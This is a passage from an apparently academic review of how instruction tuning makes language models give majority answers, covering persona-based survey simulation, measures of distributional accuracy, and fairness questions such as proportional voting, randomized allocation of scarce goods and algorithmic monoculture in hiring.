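To find where the failure comes from, Jang and colleagues used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They measured how far its answers were from five requested distributions.

| Stage | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example replies | 0.321 |
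| After preference training (DPO) | 0.411 |
| After rewards for verifiably correct answers | 0.442 |

Preference training accounts for 0.090 of the total rise of 0.206, slightly less than half. The earlier training on examples added almost as much. Each stage builds on the last, so these figures don't show what any one stage would have done alone.

Mistral 7B gives stronger evidence that preference training is only part of the cause. According to its public description, its instruction-tuned version learned from examples, without RLHF. Its error rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45, more than Llama 3.1 8B's (0.19 to 0.34) and less than Qwen2.5 7B's (0.20 to 0.54). The power of 1/β can't explain Mistral's rise, because its training had no raters' majority to sharpen. The examples usually pair each prompt with a single good reply, which may teach the model to settle on one. Rewards for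 correct answers also encourage this, because always giving the most likely answer earns the most reward.

More training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 further trained on trillions of tokens, mostly without instructions, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203.

The base models had a different prompt from the tuned ones, with three worked examples that could have helped them. Jang and colleagues ruled this out as the main explanation by using the same prompt throughout and adding the weight changes from tuning to the base model a quarter at a time. In Qwen2.5, the error rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125% of it.

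The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three failed on both five-way requests. In one exception to the overall pattern, tuning reduced Llama's error on the 70/30 request from 0.15 to 0.02. These comparisons involve only small models, because larger ones rarely come with a matching base version.

### Where instruction tuning helps

If tuning concentrates a model's answers, it should do least harm where people agree. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and gambles. A model has to predict what share of a group gives each answer. It scores 100 for a perfect match and 0 if it does no better than giving every option the same share.

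In a comparison of 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared when the entropy of the human answers reached about 0.8 of its maximum. Beyond that, tuning made predictions worse. The relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of −0.942 across groups of questions sorted by disagreement.

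With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24, close to the 75/25 split at which the majority-follower and the coin-tosser scored the same in the earlier comparison. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since many of the questions have more than two options. But a tuned model that leans towards the majority's answer and a base model that leans towards an even split would produce this pattern.

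Hu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated that tuning makes predictions more concentrated, which lowers the score by 1.74 points, but raises the score by 6.46 points in other ways, probably because tuned models follow instructions better. The net gain is 4.72 points on average, though the loss outweighs the gain on the most divisive questions.

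Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because stated percentages were much more accurate for tuned models. Some of the 6.46 points may come from this difference in method. The percentages the tuned models stated were themselves too concentrated, so the loss on divisive questions isn't just the sampling failure that Jang and colleagues found. Repeating a 70/30 split from the prompt is easier than estimating how people split.

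Training on a different kind of example can preserve the spread of answers. Centaur, the version of Llama that Cheung and colleagues also tested, was trained on choices people made in psychology experiments. Hu and colleagues found that it improved on its 70-billion-parameter base model while keeping that model's ability to predict divided opinions. The general-purpose assistant built on the same base model still scored higher overall than Centaur, 16.56 against 8.54, because it did much better where people agreed.

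Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning made little difference. On a separate benchmark, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) also found no benefit from extra reasoning, and GPT-5 models scored only slightly higher than GPT-4.1 models (59.89 against 57.04). OpenAI's smaller models did slightly better than its larger ones on that benchmark, so larger models aren't reliably better at imitating people.

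## Panels of simulated respondents

A single model that always gives the same answer to a question can't show how a population's answers vary. Researchers have therefore tried simulating a population as many people, each with a different profile. If the profiles differ as real people do, the answers might differ too, even if each simulated person gives the same answer every time a question is repeated.

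### How a panel works

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023), and researchers often call the result a "silicon sample". Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, describe the steps:

1. Take the profiles of real people from a survey, with details such as race, gender, age, ideology and party. Some later versions invent profiles that match a group's overall statistics.
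2. Turn each profile into a short first-person description, or persona, and have the model answer a question as that person, such as how they voted.
3. Pool the answers, either overall or within groups such as women or Democrats, and compare them with the real ones.

The method treats each call to the model as one random draw from the answers that people with a given profile would give. If 70% of such people would vote for a candidate, the model should name that candidate in about 70% of calls. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a text predictor that was not trained as an assistant. Most later panels use assistants, and single calls to an assistant don't behave like random draws.

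*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that even a panel with exactly the right mix of sex, age and region gives biased totals if the answers within each group are wrong.

The totals also depend on the answer format. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models respond to 210 value statements using the same set of profiles. When the personas rated their support from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the ratings counted as support. When they had to answer yes or no, support fell to 60.7%. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which people instead said yes more often when they had only two options.

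### The same problem inside each group

Suppose a population is half men and half women, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women support a policy, while the rest oppose it. Overall support is 50%. If every simulated person gives the most common answer for their sex, all the men support the policy and all the women oppose it. The gap between men and women grows from 20 points to 100, but a researcher who checked only overall support would miss this because it is still 50%.

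More detailed profiles change which differences the panel exaggerates. Suppose half of each sex live in cities and half in the countryside. Support is 90% among urban men, 30% among rural men, 70% among urban women and 10% among rural women. These figures average to the same 60% for men and 40% for women.

| Support among | People | Panel told only sex | Panel told sex and place |
|---|---|---|---|
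| Men | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Women | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| City residents | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Country residents | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the profile includes both sex and location, the panel exaggerates the difference between city and countryside but shows none between men and women, because in each place most men and most women give the same answer.

Real profiles leave out much of what decides a person's answer. If they included all of it, people with identical profiles would all agree, so their most common answer would be right for each of them and the problem would disappear.

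### How much a profile explains

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on a real participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 31 facts about each participant: their country, nine details such as age and income, and ratings of 21 personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as each person.

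Suchecki and Florès used regressions to predict the answers from the profiles, separately for the people and the two models.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of their own variation that the profile explains | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Amount of variation the profile explains (people's total = 1) | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Amount left unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

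The two models' answers differ more from profile to profile than people's do, since their figures in the second row are 2.4 and 3.2 times the human figure of 0.192. The percentages in the first row don't prove this on their own. A model that gave the exact average answer for each profile would score 100% there, because it would remove the variation among people with the same profile, but its differences between profiles would match people's and its second-row figure would be 0.192.

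Much of the extra variation in GPT-5-mini's answers comes from profile details that affect them differently from people's answers, rather than from magnified real differences. By a rough calculation from the published results, about 0.20 of the model's 0.468 follows the pattern in people's answers, which is about as much as people show themselves, and the other 0.27 comes from these details. For example, valuing equal treatment accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's support for reducing income differences, but in GPT-5-mini's answers it accounts for variation equal to 23% of the human total. Both models tend to give the most weight to the value closest in meaning to the question.

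GPT-5-mini also understates some differences. On average, country accounts for 0.060 of the variation in people's answers but only 0.037 in the model's, whereas personal values account for 0.072 in people's answers and 0.351 in the model's. 89% of GPT-5-mini's personas were "quite interested" in politics, compared with a third of people, so answers to that question could vary little between profiles.

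Running the same personas again adds little of the missing variety. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as each of 1,000 people, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that their profiles don't explain. Removing information didn't help either. When Suchecki and Florès deleted the three most influential facts for each question, the share of the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%.

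Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two Claude and two Llama models on two other surveys, the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and found exaggerated group differences. Their "stereotyping index" takes the share of variation in a model's answers that group membership explains and subtracts the same share for people's answers. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Like the percentages in the table, this index can rise just because a model's answers vary too little within each group.

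Chen and colleagues also measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest support for a position, to show how the models could mislead a team deciding which group to target. Claude Sonnet 4.6's median gap was 2.3 times the human one on the US survey and 2.5 times on the world survey. In 28% of its comparisons on the world survey, real groups differed by at most 10 points while the simulated groups differed by at least 25. When asked whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real groups with different education levels differed by less than 5 points, while the simulated groups differed by 74. An agent that gives each group's majority answer would produce splits like this whenever support is above 50% in one group and below 50% in another.

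Some of the models' smaller gaps between groups may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues calculated the human gaps from the full surveys but used only about 100 profiles per question for the models. If exactly 20% of each of seven groups held a view, samples of 14 people per group would show a gap of nearly 30 points between the highest and lowest groups, on average. Even a model that imitated people perfectly would therefore seem to exaggerate their differences. But chance can't explain the 74-point gap, and Suchecki and Florès's much larger sample avoids the problem.

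Exaggeration alone would leave the groups in the right order, but some panels get the order wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated Korean citizens' answers differed from those in a real survey by 29 points on average across demographic groups. On an environmental question that divided the personas, the simulation ordered the groups as the survey did in only 10 of 22 comparisons. Support was lowest among personas aged 60 and over, at 32%. Among real people, 53% of that age group were supportive, slightly more than the 49% of people in their twenties.

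### One persona asked fifty times

Jang and colleagues tested the assumption that each call is a random draw. They took 100 opinion questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys. GPT-4o answered each question once as each of 100 personas, whose race, sex, age, education, income and party matched the mix in a Pew survey. For 20 of the questions, the researchers also had five personas answer each question 50 times. All 50 answers were the same in 57% of these persona–question pairs, and more than nine-tenths were the same in 80% of pairs.

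People in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study mostly repeated their own answers, so a persona that never changes its answer may imitate one person well enough. But here each persona represents everyone who shares its six attributes, and those people disagree. A panel of fixed personas could still match the population if enough personas took each side. GPT-4o's panel did not match it, as the first row of the next table shows.

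| Method | Average total variation distance from the Pew results |
|---|---|
| 100 personas, one call each | 0.46 |
| 100 personas copied from people who answered that question | 0.48 |
| 100 personas with varied prompts | 0.36 |
| One call asking for the population's shares, with no personas | 0.22 |

The second row is statistically indistinguishable from the first, so the choice of profiles doesn't explain the error. GPT-4o did much better when it estimated the percentages directly (last row). Even on the 25 questions where its direct estimates were worst, they had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the panel.

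Some uses, such as a simulation in which the characters talk to each other, require a separate answer from each simulated person. For these, Jang and colleagues propose prompt perturbation, which varies the wording without changing the profile or the meaning of the question. For each call, the software picks one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings and one of three ways of placing the profile in the prompt, which gives 36 combinations. This still takes only one call per persona. It reduced the panel's error by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36.

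Almost any extra spread would bring such a concentrated panel closer to people, so the improvement might be mere noise. Three results suggest otherwise:

- The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans went in the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%. Pure noise would have blurred the difference between the parties.
- Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening of the prompt barely altered the answers and brought no improvement.
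- In two smaller open models, the pooled answers moved towards the shares that the same model gave when asked directly, and ended up closer to those shares than to an even split.

Even so, the panel did worse than the direct estimate, and the varied prompts removed less than half of that disadvantage. Jang and colleagues also can't explain why a persona's answer changes when only the order of the options changes.

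### Guessing one person or matching the population

When a profile explains only 19% of the variation in people's answers, a panel can't both guess individuals' answers as accurately as possible and match the spread of the population. If the variance of people's answers is 1, guessing the average answer for each person's profile gives the smallest mean squared error, 0.81. But those guesses have a variance of only 0.19, so the panel's answers are far too uniform. Giving each persona the answer of a random person with the same profile restores the full variance but doubles the mean squared error to 1.62, because the random answer and the real one each vary around the profile's average.

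The same calculation gives a benchmark for the individual answers in Suchecki and Florès's study. Simulated answers correlated with those of the matching real people at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès conclude that their results don't support using such respondents as "digital twins" of individuals. But the answers of two real people with the same profile would correlate at only about 0.19, while the best possible guess from the profile would reach about 0.44. The models therefore guess individual answers somewhat better than copying the answer of a random person with the same profile would, but much less well than the best possible guess.

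When a question has separate answer options, the guess most likely to match a randomly chosen person is the group's most common answer. Li and colleagues prove this for any number of options. If a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of people give answer *i* and the model gives it with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of a match is the sum of the products *p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>*. This sum can't exceed the largest *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common answer. Li and colleagues suggest that training models to be accurate encourages them to do this, at the expense of minority views.

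Chen and colleagues' results can be used to test whether personas give their group's most common answer. One of their benchmarks is a lookup table that always gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, so personas that did the same would score as well as the table. On the US survey, the table and the best model were both right 58.9% of the time, which could be because the model's personas gave the most common answers. On the world survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, but the four models were right only 17–25% of the time when they gave a single answer, so their personas must often have given answers that were not the most common in their group.

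In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) examined how prompts that improve individual guesses affect the predicted shares of the population giving each answer. Three models predicted two vaccine attitudes for 340 Americans from six facts about each person, including age, education and party. The six prompts differed in where party appeared in the profile and whether the task was presented casually or as a formal survey record. They scored individual guesses with weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the overall shares, they measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the shares among real people.

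On confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa by 0.046 on average but moved its distribution 0.036 scale points further from people's. The same prompts brought the distributions of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer to people's. Claude's mean squared error rose slightly, so its gain in kappa didn't come from smaller errors. Kappa also depends on how widely the guesses spread, so it can rise when the guesses become more varied but no more accurate.

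Most prompt changes didn't require a tradeoff between guessing individual answers well and matching the overall distribution. In 15 of the 17 comparisons where a prompt change clearly affected the distribution, it brought the distribution closer to people's. The two goals conflict once a model already makes good use of the profile, and these models often didn't. With the original prompt, a simple regression on the same six facts had a higher kappa than the model in four of six comparisons. Some of the models' errors were very large. GPT-5.4-mini had every persona agree that vaccines are safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 34% disagree, compared with 4% of people. A quarter of people neither agreed nor disagreed, but no model gave that answer for more than 5% of them. Fixing errors like these can improve both the individual guesses and the totals.

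Listing the profile as separate fields helped in this study, as it did in Moon and colleagues' instant noodle experiment. Having the models write out their reasoning before answering made the match with people's distributions worse there. For the choice of brand, the best model was much closer to people than a forecast that ignored the promotions and always gave the overall human shares. For the number of packets, even the best model was more than twice as far from people as that forecast. Several models came reasonably close to the average number of packets, so comparing only averages would have missed the problem.

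### Alternatives to role-play

The simplest alternative is to ask for percentages instead of a single answer. This worked for Chen and colleagues, who asked for the probability of each answer given a profile. On the US survey, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's shares fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. However, asking for percentages didn't reliably reduce the exaggeration of group differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6's median stereotyping index on the US survey was 0.104 with percentages and 0.081 with single answers. On the world survey, it was about the same with both. The format also worked poorly with small models, and 85% of Llama 8B's replies on the world survey were unusable. Separate percentages for each question also don't show which answers go together in the same person.

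Fine-tuning on human responses gives the model a different target from the single good reply in ordinary assistant training. In survey data, people with similar profiles give different answers to the same question, and the model learns to give a high probability to whatever each person actually said. The usual score is the logarithm of that probability, and it is highest on average when the model reproduces the human shares. On a 65/35 question, a model that gives those probabilities scores

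0.65 × ln 0.65 + 0.35 × ln 0.35 = −0.65,

while one that gives A a probability of 99% scores −1.62. A score that counted only correct guesses would have favoured the second model.

Training a model on individual answers from past experiments can bring the distribution of its answers closer to that of people's answers, even in new experiments. The gain is larger when the training data include other conditions of the same experiment. Chen and colleagues note that models trained to match countries' survey results also predict groups better but still generalise poorly.

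Base models vary their answers more than assistants do, but they often tend towards an even split between the answer options, so a panel of them can look suitably varied without reflecting people's views.

### How many people a simulation is worth

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, compare simulations with the size of a real poll. If a share *θ<sub>k</sub>* of the population would choose option *k*, a random sample of *n* people has an expected squared error, added up over the options, of *V*/*n*, where

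*V* = Σ *θ<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *θ<sub>k</sub>*).

A simulation with an average squared error of *G* is as accurate as *r* = *V*/*G* random respondents. The researchers average *V* and *G* over many questions, because a simulation can look good or bad on a single question by luck.

By this measure, an agent that always gives the majority's answer is worth few respondents. On questions that split 65/35, *V* is 0.455 and the agent's squared error is 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245, so it is worth 1.9 respondents. With two options and a majority share of *p*, the agent is worth *p*/(1 − *p*) respondents, which is 9 at 90/10 and just over one at 51/49. Guessing an even split on the 65/35 questions is worth about ten respondents.

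Bang and colleagues asked 16 models to estimate directly what share of people gave each answer to 961 questions from older surveys. The estimates were as accurate as a sample of 6 to 23 respondents, depending on the model. Using another country's real result for the same question was as accurate as a sample of 10. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49 respondents, probably because most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. Simulating a panel of 16 personas was not consistently more accurate than asking for a direct estimate.

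A simulation can still add to a real survey. Twenty respondents combined with a simulation worth 23 are as accurate as 43 respondents, provided the researcher weights the simulation as if it were 23 people. If 100 people show 60% support and this simulation predicts 70%, the combined estimate is

(100 × 60% + 23 × 70%) / 123 = 61.9%.

Combining models adds almost nothing. If the 16 models made unrelated errors, together they would be worth 207 respondents on the older surveys. In fact, they were worth about 25, compared with 23 for Claude Fable 5.2 alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

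Real results from the same survey helped much more, especially with group differences. On a set of weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates of a group's answers, made without any real data, were as accurate as a sample of 27 respondents from that group. For broad groups such as men and women, the best model was as accurate as a sample of 34, while assuming that every group matched the real overall result was as accurate as a sample of 179.

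When Claude Fable 5.2 had the real overall result in its prompt, its average worth across 20 kinds of group rose from 27 to 163. Most of the improvement came from correcting the overall level, since adding the model's predicted gap between a group and the whole population to the real overall result was worth 116. The predicted gaps must therefore have been fairly accurate, even though personas in other studies often exaggerated such gaps. Claude Fable 5.2 may have done better because it is newer or because it estimated percentages instead of playing individuals.

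These averages are a poor guide to any single question. The worst tenth of the older questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. The model was also worth only 13 to 17 respondents on the surveys covering Africa, Latin America and a wide range of other countries.

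## The right comparison when one system acts for many people

A researcher who simulates a population with a language model wants the model to give each answer about as often as people do. Most models are instead used to give advice, screen job applications or choose products for people, and matching human frequencies may be the wrong goal for those jobs. In their kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues defended comparing one model with many people by arguing that a hospital would query a single system repeatedly. That is a reason to look at the system's decisions in total, but it doesn't settle how those decisions should be distributed.

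### Five benchmarks

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al.) describes three ways for a model to reflect people's differences. The model can match a population's distribution of answers, adopt the perspective of a particular user or group, or present every reasonable view. A researcher could also compare the model with the majority's choice, or with a standard that doesn't depend on what people think.

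Always giving the majority's choice is the easiest rule to apply. The system needs no information about the individual user, and if it has to give everyone the same answer, no other answer would please more people. But users in the minority never get the answer they prefer, however often the question comes up.

Matching the distribution is the natural goal for simulating a population or testing a survey before sending it out. Sorensen and colleagues see several difficulties with using it for other purposes. The model would often express harmful opinions that many people hold. Somebody has to choose the population, and it isn't obvious whose opinions a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match. For many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people would give each answer. Randomness is also a problem when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

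A model is "steerable" if it can faithfully adopt a given perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerability in which the model is steered to a single user's values. The case for personalisation is strongest when the user is the one affected by the result. But the system has to find out what the user wants, and it may stereotype people if it guesses from broad traits such as age or nationality. Developers also have to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt.

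Overton pluralism, a term from Sorensen and colleagues, compares a model's response with the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political term for the span of acceptable opinion. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The model presents all such answers and leaves the decision to the user, who might otherwise follow one confident recommendation without knowing there were others. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train even a small model to reply this way. Someone still has to decide what is reasonable, and a window that is too wide gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones. A self-driving car can't use this benchmark because it has to choose a single action.

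A standard independent of opinion might be a measurement, a law or the results of medical trials. If 60% of people would guess the wrong dose of a drug, a model should not base its recommendation on their guesses. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. Under the second condition, a nearly universal mistake would count as correct. In most of the moral dilemmas that researchers give to models, people also disagree about the standard itself.

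Of the five benchmarks, only the distribution requires an agent to vary its answers to identical questions from identical users. A deterministic agent can follow the majority, the individual user or an independent standard, and it can list the same range of views every time. So its lack of variation is a fault in itself only if the distribution is the right benchmark.

### A million users with a private choice

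Suppose a million users each ask an assistant to plan their free evening. The assistant can recommend staying in, which 600,000 of them prefer, or going out, which the other 400,000 prefer. The table compares three rules. The third assumes the assistant guesses each user's preference correctly 80% of the time in both groups.

| Rule | Users it suits | Of the 600,000 | Of the 400,000 | Evenings in |
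|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommend staying in | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Draw at random, 60/40 | 520,000 | 360,000 | 160,000 | 60% |
| Infer each user's wish | 800,000 | 480,000 | 320,000 | 56% |

The random draw suits 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of people, the fewest of the three assistants, even though it matches the population's distribution exactly. It recommends the right number of evenings out, but 240,000 of the 400,000 go to people who would rather stay in. A pollster would prefer this assistant because it reproduces the distribution, but its users would have good reason to prefer either of the other two.

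Inferring each person's choice beats using the majority's choice for everyone only if the inferences are right more than 60% of the time, which isn't guaranteed. In the kidney study, smaller models exceeded 60% only after training on other choices by the same people. Overall accuracy also may not show who benefits. An assistant that suited all 600,000 people in the majority and half of the minority would also be right 80% of the time.

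Asking users what they want would suit nearly everyone, though they would have to answer a question. For a choice like this one, the assistant that always recommends staying in is at fault because it ignores what the user wants, and adding randomness would make that worse.

### One outcome for everybody

A town can paint its bridge only one colour. If 60% of residents want green and 40% want red, painting it green pleases 60% of them, while choosing by a 60/40 lottery pleases 52% on average. When people on both sides care equally about a single decision, the majority's choice is usually the best.

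The case weakens when the same people vote on one decision after another. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a fixed majority of 51% would then get its way every time. They study voting rules under which, if x% of voters always agree, they have a say in at least about x% of the decisions.

One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, tracks a load for each person. Every decision adds one unit of load, which supporters of the winning option split between them, and the rule picks the option whose supporters would end up with the smallest load each. With 60 people on one side and 40 on the other, the majority wins the first decision because its members would each carry 1/60 rather than 1/40. A second win would bring their load to 2/60 each, which is more than 1/40, so the minority wins the next one. Over five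 decisions, the majority wins three and the minority two.

Average satisfaction falls from 60% to 52%, the same as with the lottery, but the minority no longer depends on luck. Two fixed and opposed groups are also an unfavourable case for such rules. Chandak and colleagues tested them on real ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, where voters choose candidates for many offices and decide local questions. Proportional approval voting, another of the rules, spread satisfaction more evenly than majority voting did and barely lowered the average. Real voters probably agree across party lines often enough that the minority can win some decisions without lowering average satisfaction much. However, proportional approval voting requires all the votes on all the issues in advance, so a system that answers requests as they arrive can't use it. Sequential Phragmén doesn't require votes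 on future issues.

There are objections to both. Under any proportional rule, people can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want, and if a rule decides issues one at a time, their order can affect who wins. In their basic form, the rules give every decision equal weight, so a minority could get its way on the colour of the bridge but not on the site of the hospital. They also give every opinion its share, including discriminatory ones.

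A single model trained on everybody's choices can follow the majority rather than blend their views in proportion. Chandak and colleagues tested this with the Moral Machine data on self-driving cars. They trained a separate model for each of 197 countries, plus a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. Then they generated 100 decisions on which the country models disagreed. In 84% of them, the combined model picked the option with the most votes from the country models. The proportional rules matched its choices less often and satisfied the countries more equally. The combined model was a simple statistical model of choices with no assistant training, so its tendency to follow the majority did not come from the training that sharpens a language model's answers.

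### How averaging shrinks a minority's share

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed automating such decisions and estimated the preferences of 1.3 million Moral Machine players from about 18 million choices. It describes each player by a list of weights for the features of a dilemma, such as the number of people at risk. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses what happens when a designer averages these weights and has the car follow the average.

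They consider two groups, each with identical members, and count how often the car sides with the minority when the groups disagree. By their formula, a minority of 40% wins 37% of disputes if the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas, 26% if they disagree on five-sixths, and 11% if they disagree on 94%. The more often the groups disagree, the more their opposing weights cancel out, so the majority's extra weight settles most cases.

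If people can misreport their weights, the majority can always exaggerate enough to make the average equal what it really wants. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

Under random dictatorship, the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 40% minority then wins 40% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. Economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. The outcome also depends heavily on how often the system draws a person. Drawing a new person for every dilemma spreads the decisions between the groups, whereas drawing one person for the whole fleet of cars would let one group win every dispute.

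Another idea is to give every voter an AI delegate. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared how 180 students and 180 simulated voters voted on dividing 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 city projects in Zurich. The simulated voters used GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, which are now old models, and their votes varied less than the students' did. This matters because a proportional rule can't protect a minority whose delegates vote with the majority. Raising the temperature to add variety made the votes match individual students less well, but describing each student's own priorities to the model helped.

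### When disagreement is error

Sometimes people disagree because some of them are wrong. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a lorry is too heavy for a bridge. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time, so a system that always follows the majority is far more reliable than the people it learned from. A system that copied their distribution of answers would also copy their mistakes and be right only 60% of the time.

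The calculation fails if people share a misconception. If 60% of them believe the same false rule of thumb about bridges and the other 40% are right, a system that follows the majority is wrong every time, while one that copies a person chosen at random is right 40% of the time. When an engineer can calculate the load, that is a better way than either to decide whether to let the lorry cross.

### Scarce goods and harms

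Suppose hospitals have 1,000 kidneys to allocate, and each one could go to a patient of type A or type B. Sixty percent of doctors slightly prefer type A and 40% slightly prefer type B. If 1,000 different doctors each decide one case, about 600 kidneys go to type A and 400 to type B. If the hospitals instead use one system that follows the majority of doctors, all 1,000 go to type A.

No doctor's preference has changed, and the system's preference may be as slight as theirs. If we tested how much it would give up to save a type A patient, we might find nothing unusual. Yet a type B patient's chance has gone from 40% to zero. The complaint that the system is extreme is justified here, because the allocation is extreme even though no preference is. The same would happen with harms. If 60% of people would have a car protect its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and every car did so,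 pedestrians would bear the harm every time.

The doctors' 60/40 result is fairer to type B patients only by accident. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for randomizing such allocations deliberately. They build on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which people have claims to a good on grounds such as need or merit. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, fairness gives them equal chances. Broome finds it implausible that someone whose claim is slightly weaker should have no chance at all. He therefore proposes a lottery in which people with stronger claims get better odds and people with weaker claims still get a chance. The loser's claim isn't satisfied, but having had a chance at the kidney is the next best thing.

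The odds in such a lottery depend on the strength of the patients' claims, which may have little to do with how many people favour each patient. If opinion splits 60/40 between two patients with equal claims, each should still have a 50% chance. A system that copied the population's split would also be wrong by Broome's standard, though less wrong than one that always chose the same type of patient.

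Jain and colleagues discuss two pairs of patients. In one, the patients' chances of surviving with the kidney are 51% and 49%, and in the other they are 99% and 1%. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that a lottery would be very unfair in cases like the second, if the patient with the weak claim won. The objection can't rest on the average cost. If the odds are proportional to the chances of survival, the lottery lowers the expected survival rate by 0.98 percentage points in both cases:

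- In the close case, the second patient wins 49% of the time, and survival falls by two points when that happens.
- In the lopsided case, the second patient wins 1% of the time, and survival falls by 98 points when that happens.

Hooker objects to the rare draw with a terrible outcome. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives part of the supply to the people with the strongest claims and allocates the rest by a draw only among those close to the cut-off.

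They tested how much less accurate selection becomes with a partial lottery, using Swiss data from 2003 and predictions of who would stay unemployed for at least a year. Of the people in the data who had received no support, 44% stayed unemployed that long. If a programme had places for a quarter of these people and chose those with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those chosen would have been long-term unemployed. Giving half the places to the people at highest predicted risk and filling the rest by lottery from people on either side of the cut-off lowered that figure by 0.8 percentage points. The drop was small because, near the cut-off, the ranking identified the long-term unemployed only slightly better than a lottery did.

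In simulations in which several organisations made such decisions, partial lotteries also reduced the share of people every organisation rejected. In one case, giving up 2% of the expected benefit cut that share by more than 20%.

Someone who thinks only total benefit matters will see even a small loss as a reason to reject the lottery. Jain and colleagues answer that the apparent loss is sometimes within the error of the predictions. They also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court should judge each defendant on the facts, not in competition with other defendants. They think human inconsistency is a poor substitute for a designed lottery, because social bias can concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

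### The same vendor at many employers

An algorithmic monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The best evidence from a deployed system comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning. The vendor, pymetrics, scored the applicants with models it had trained to recognise people who played like an employer's current staff. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications, which usually meant that no human considered them.

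Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got ten negative recommendations, more than the researchers would expect from independent decisions. They compared this with an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, where the rate of repeated rejection was very close to what independent decisions would produce. But that study probably understates how often human recruiters would all reject the same real applicant. The earlier researchers wrote the applications themselves, so the applicants were likely more alike than real ones are. Real applicants differ in ability, and even recruiters who never spoke to each other would tend to turn down the same weak ones.

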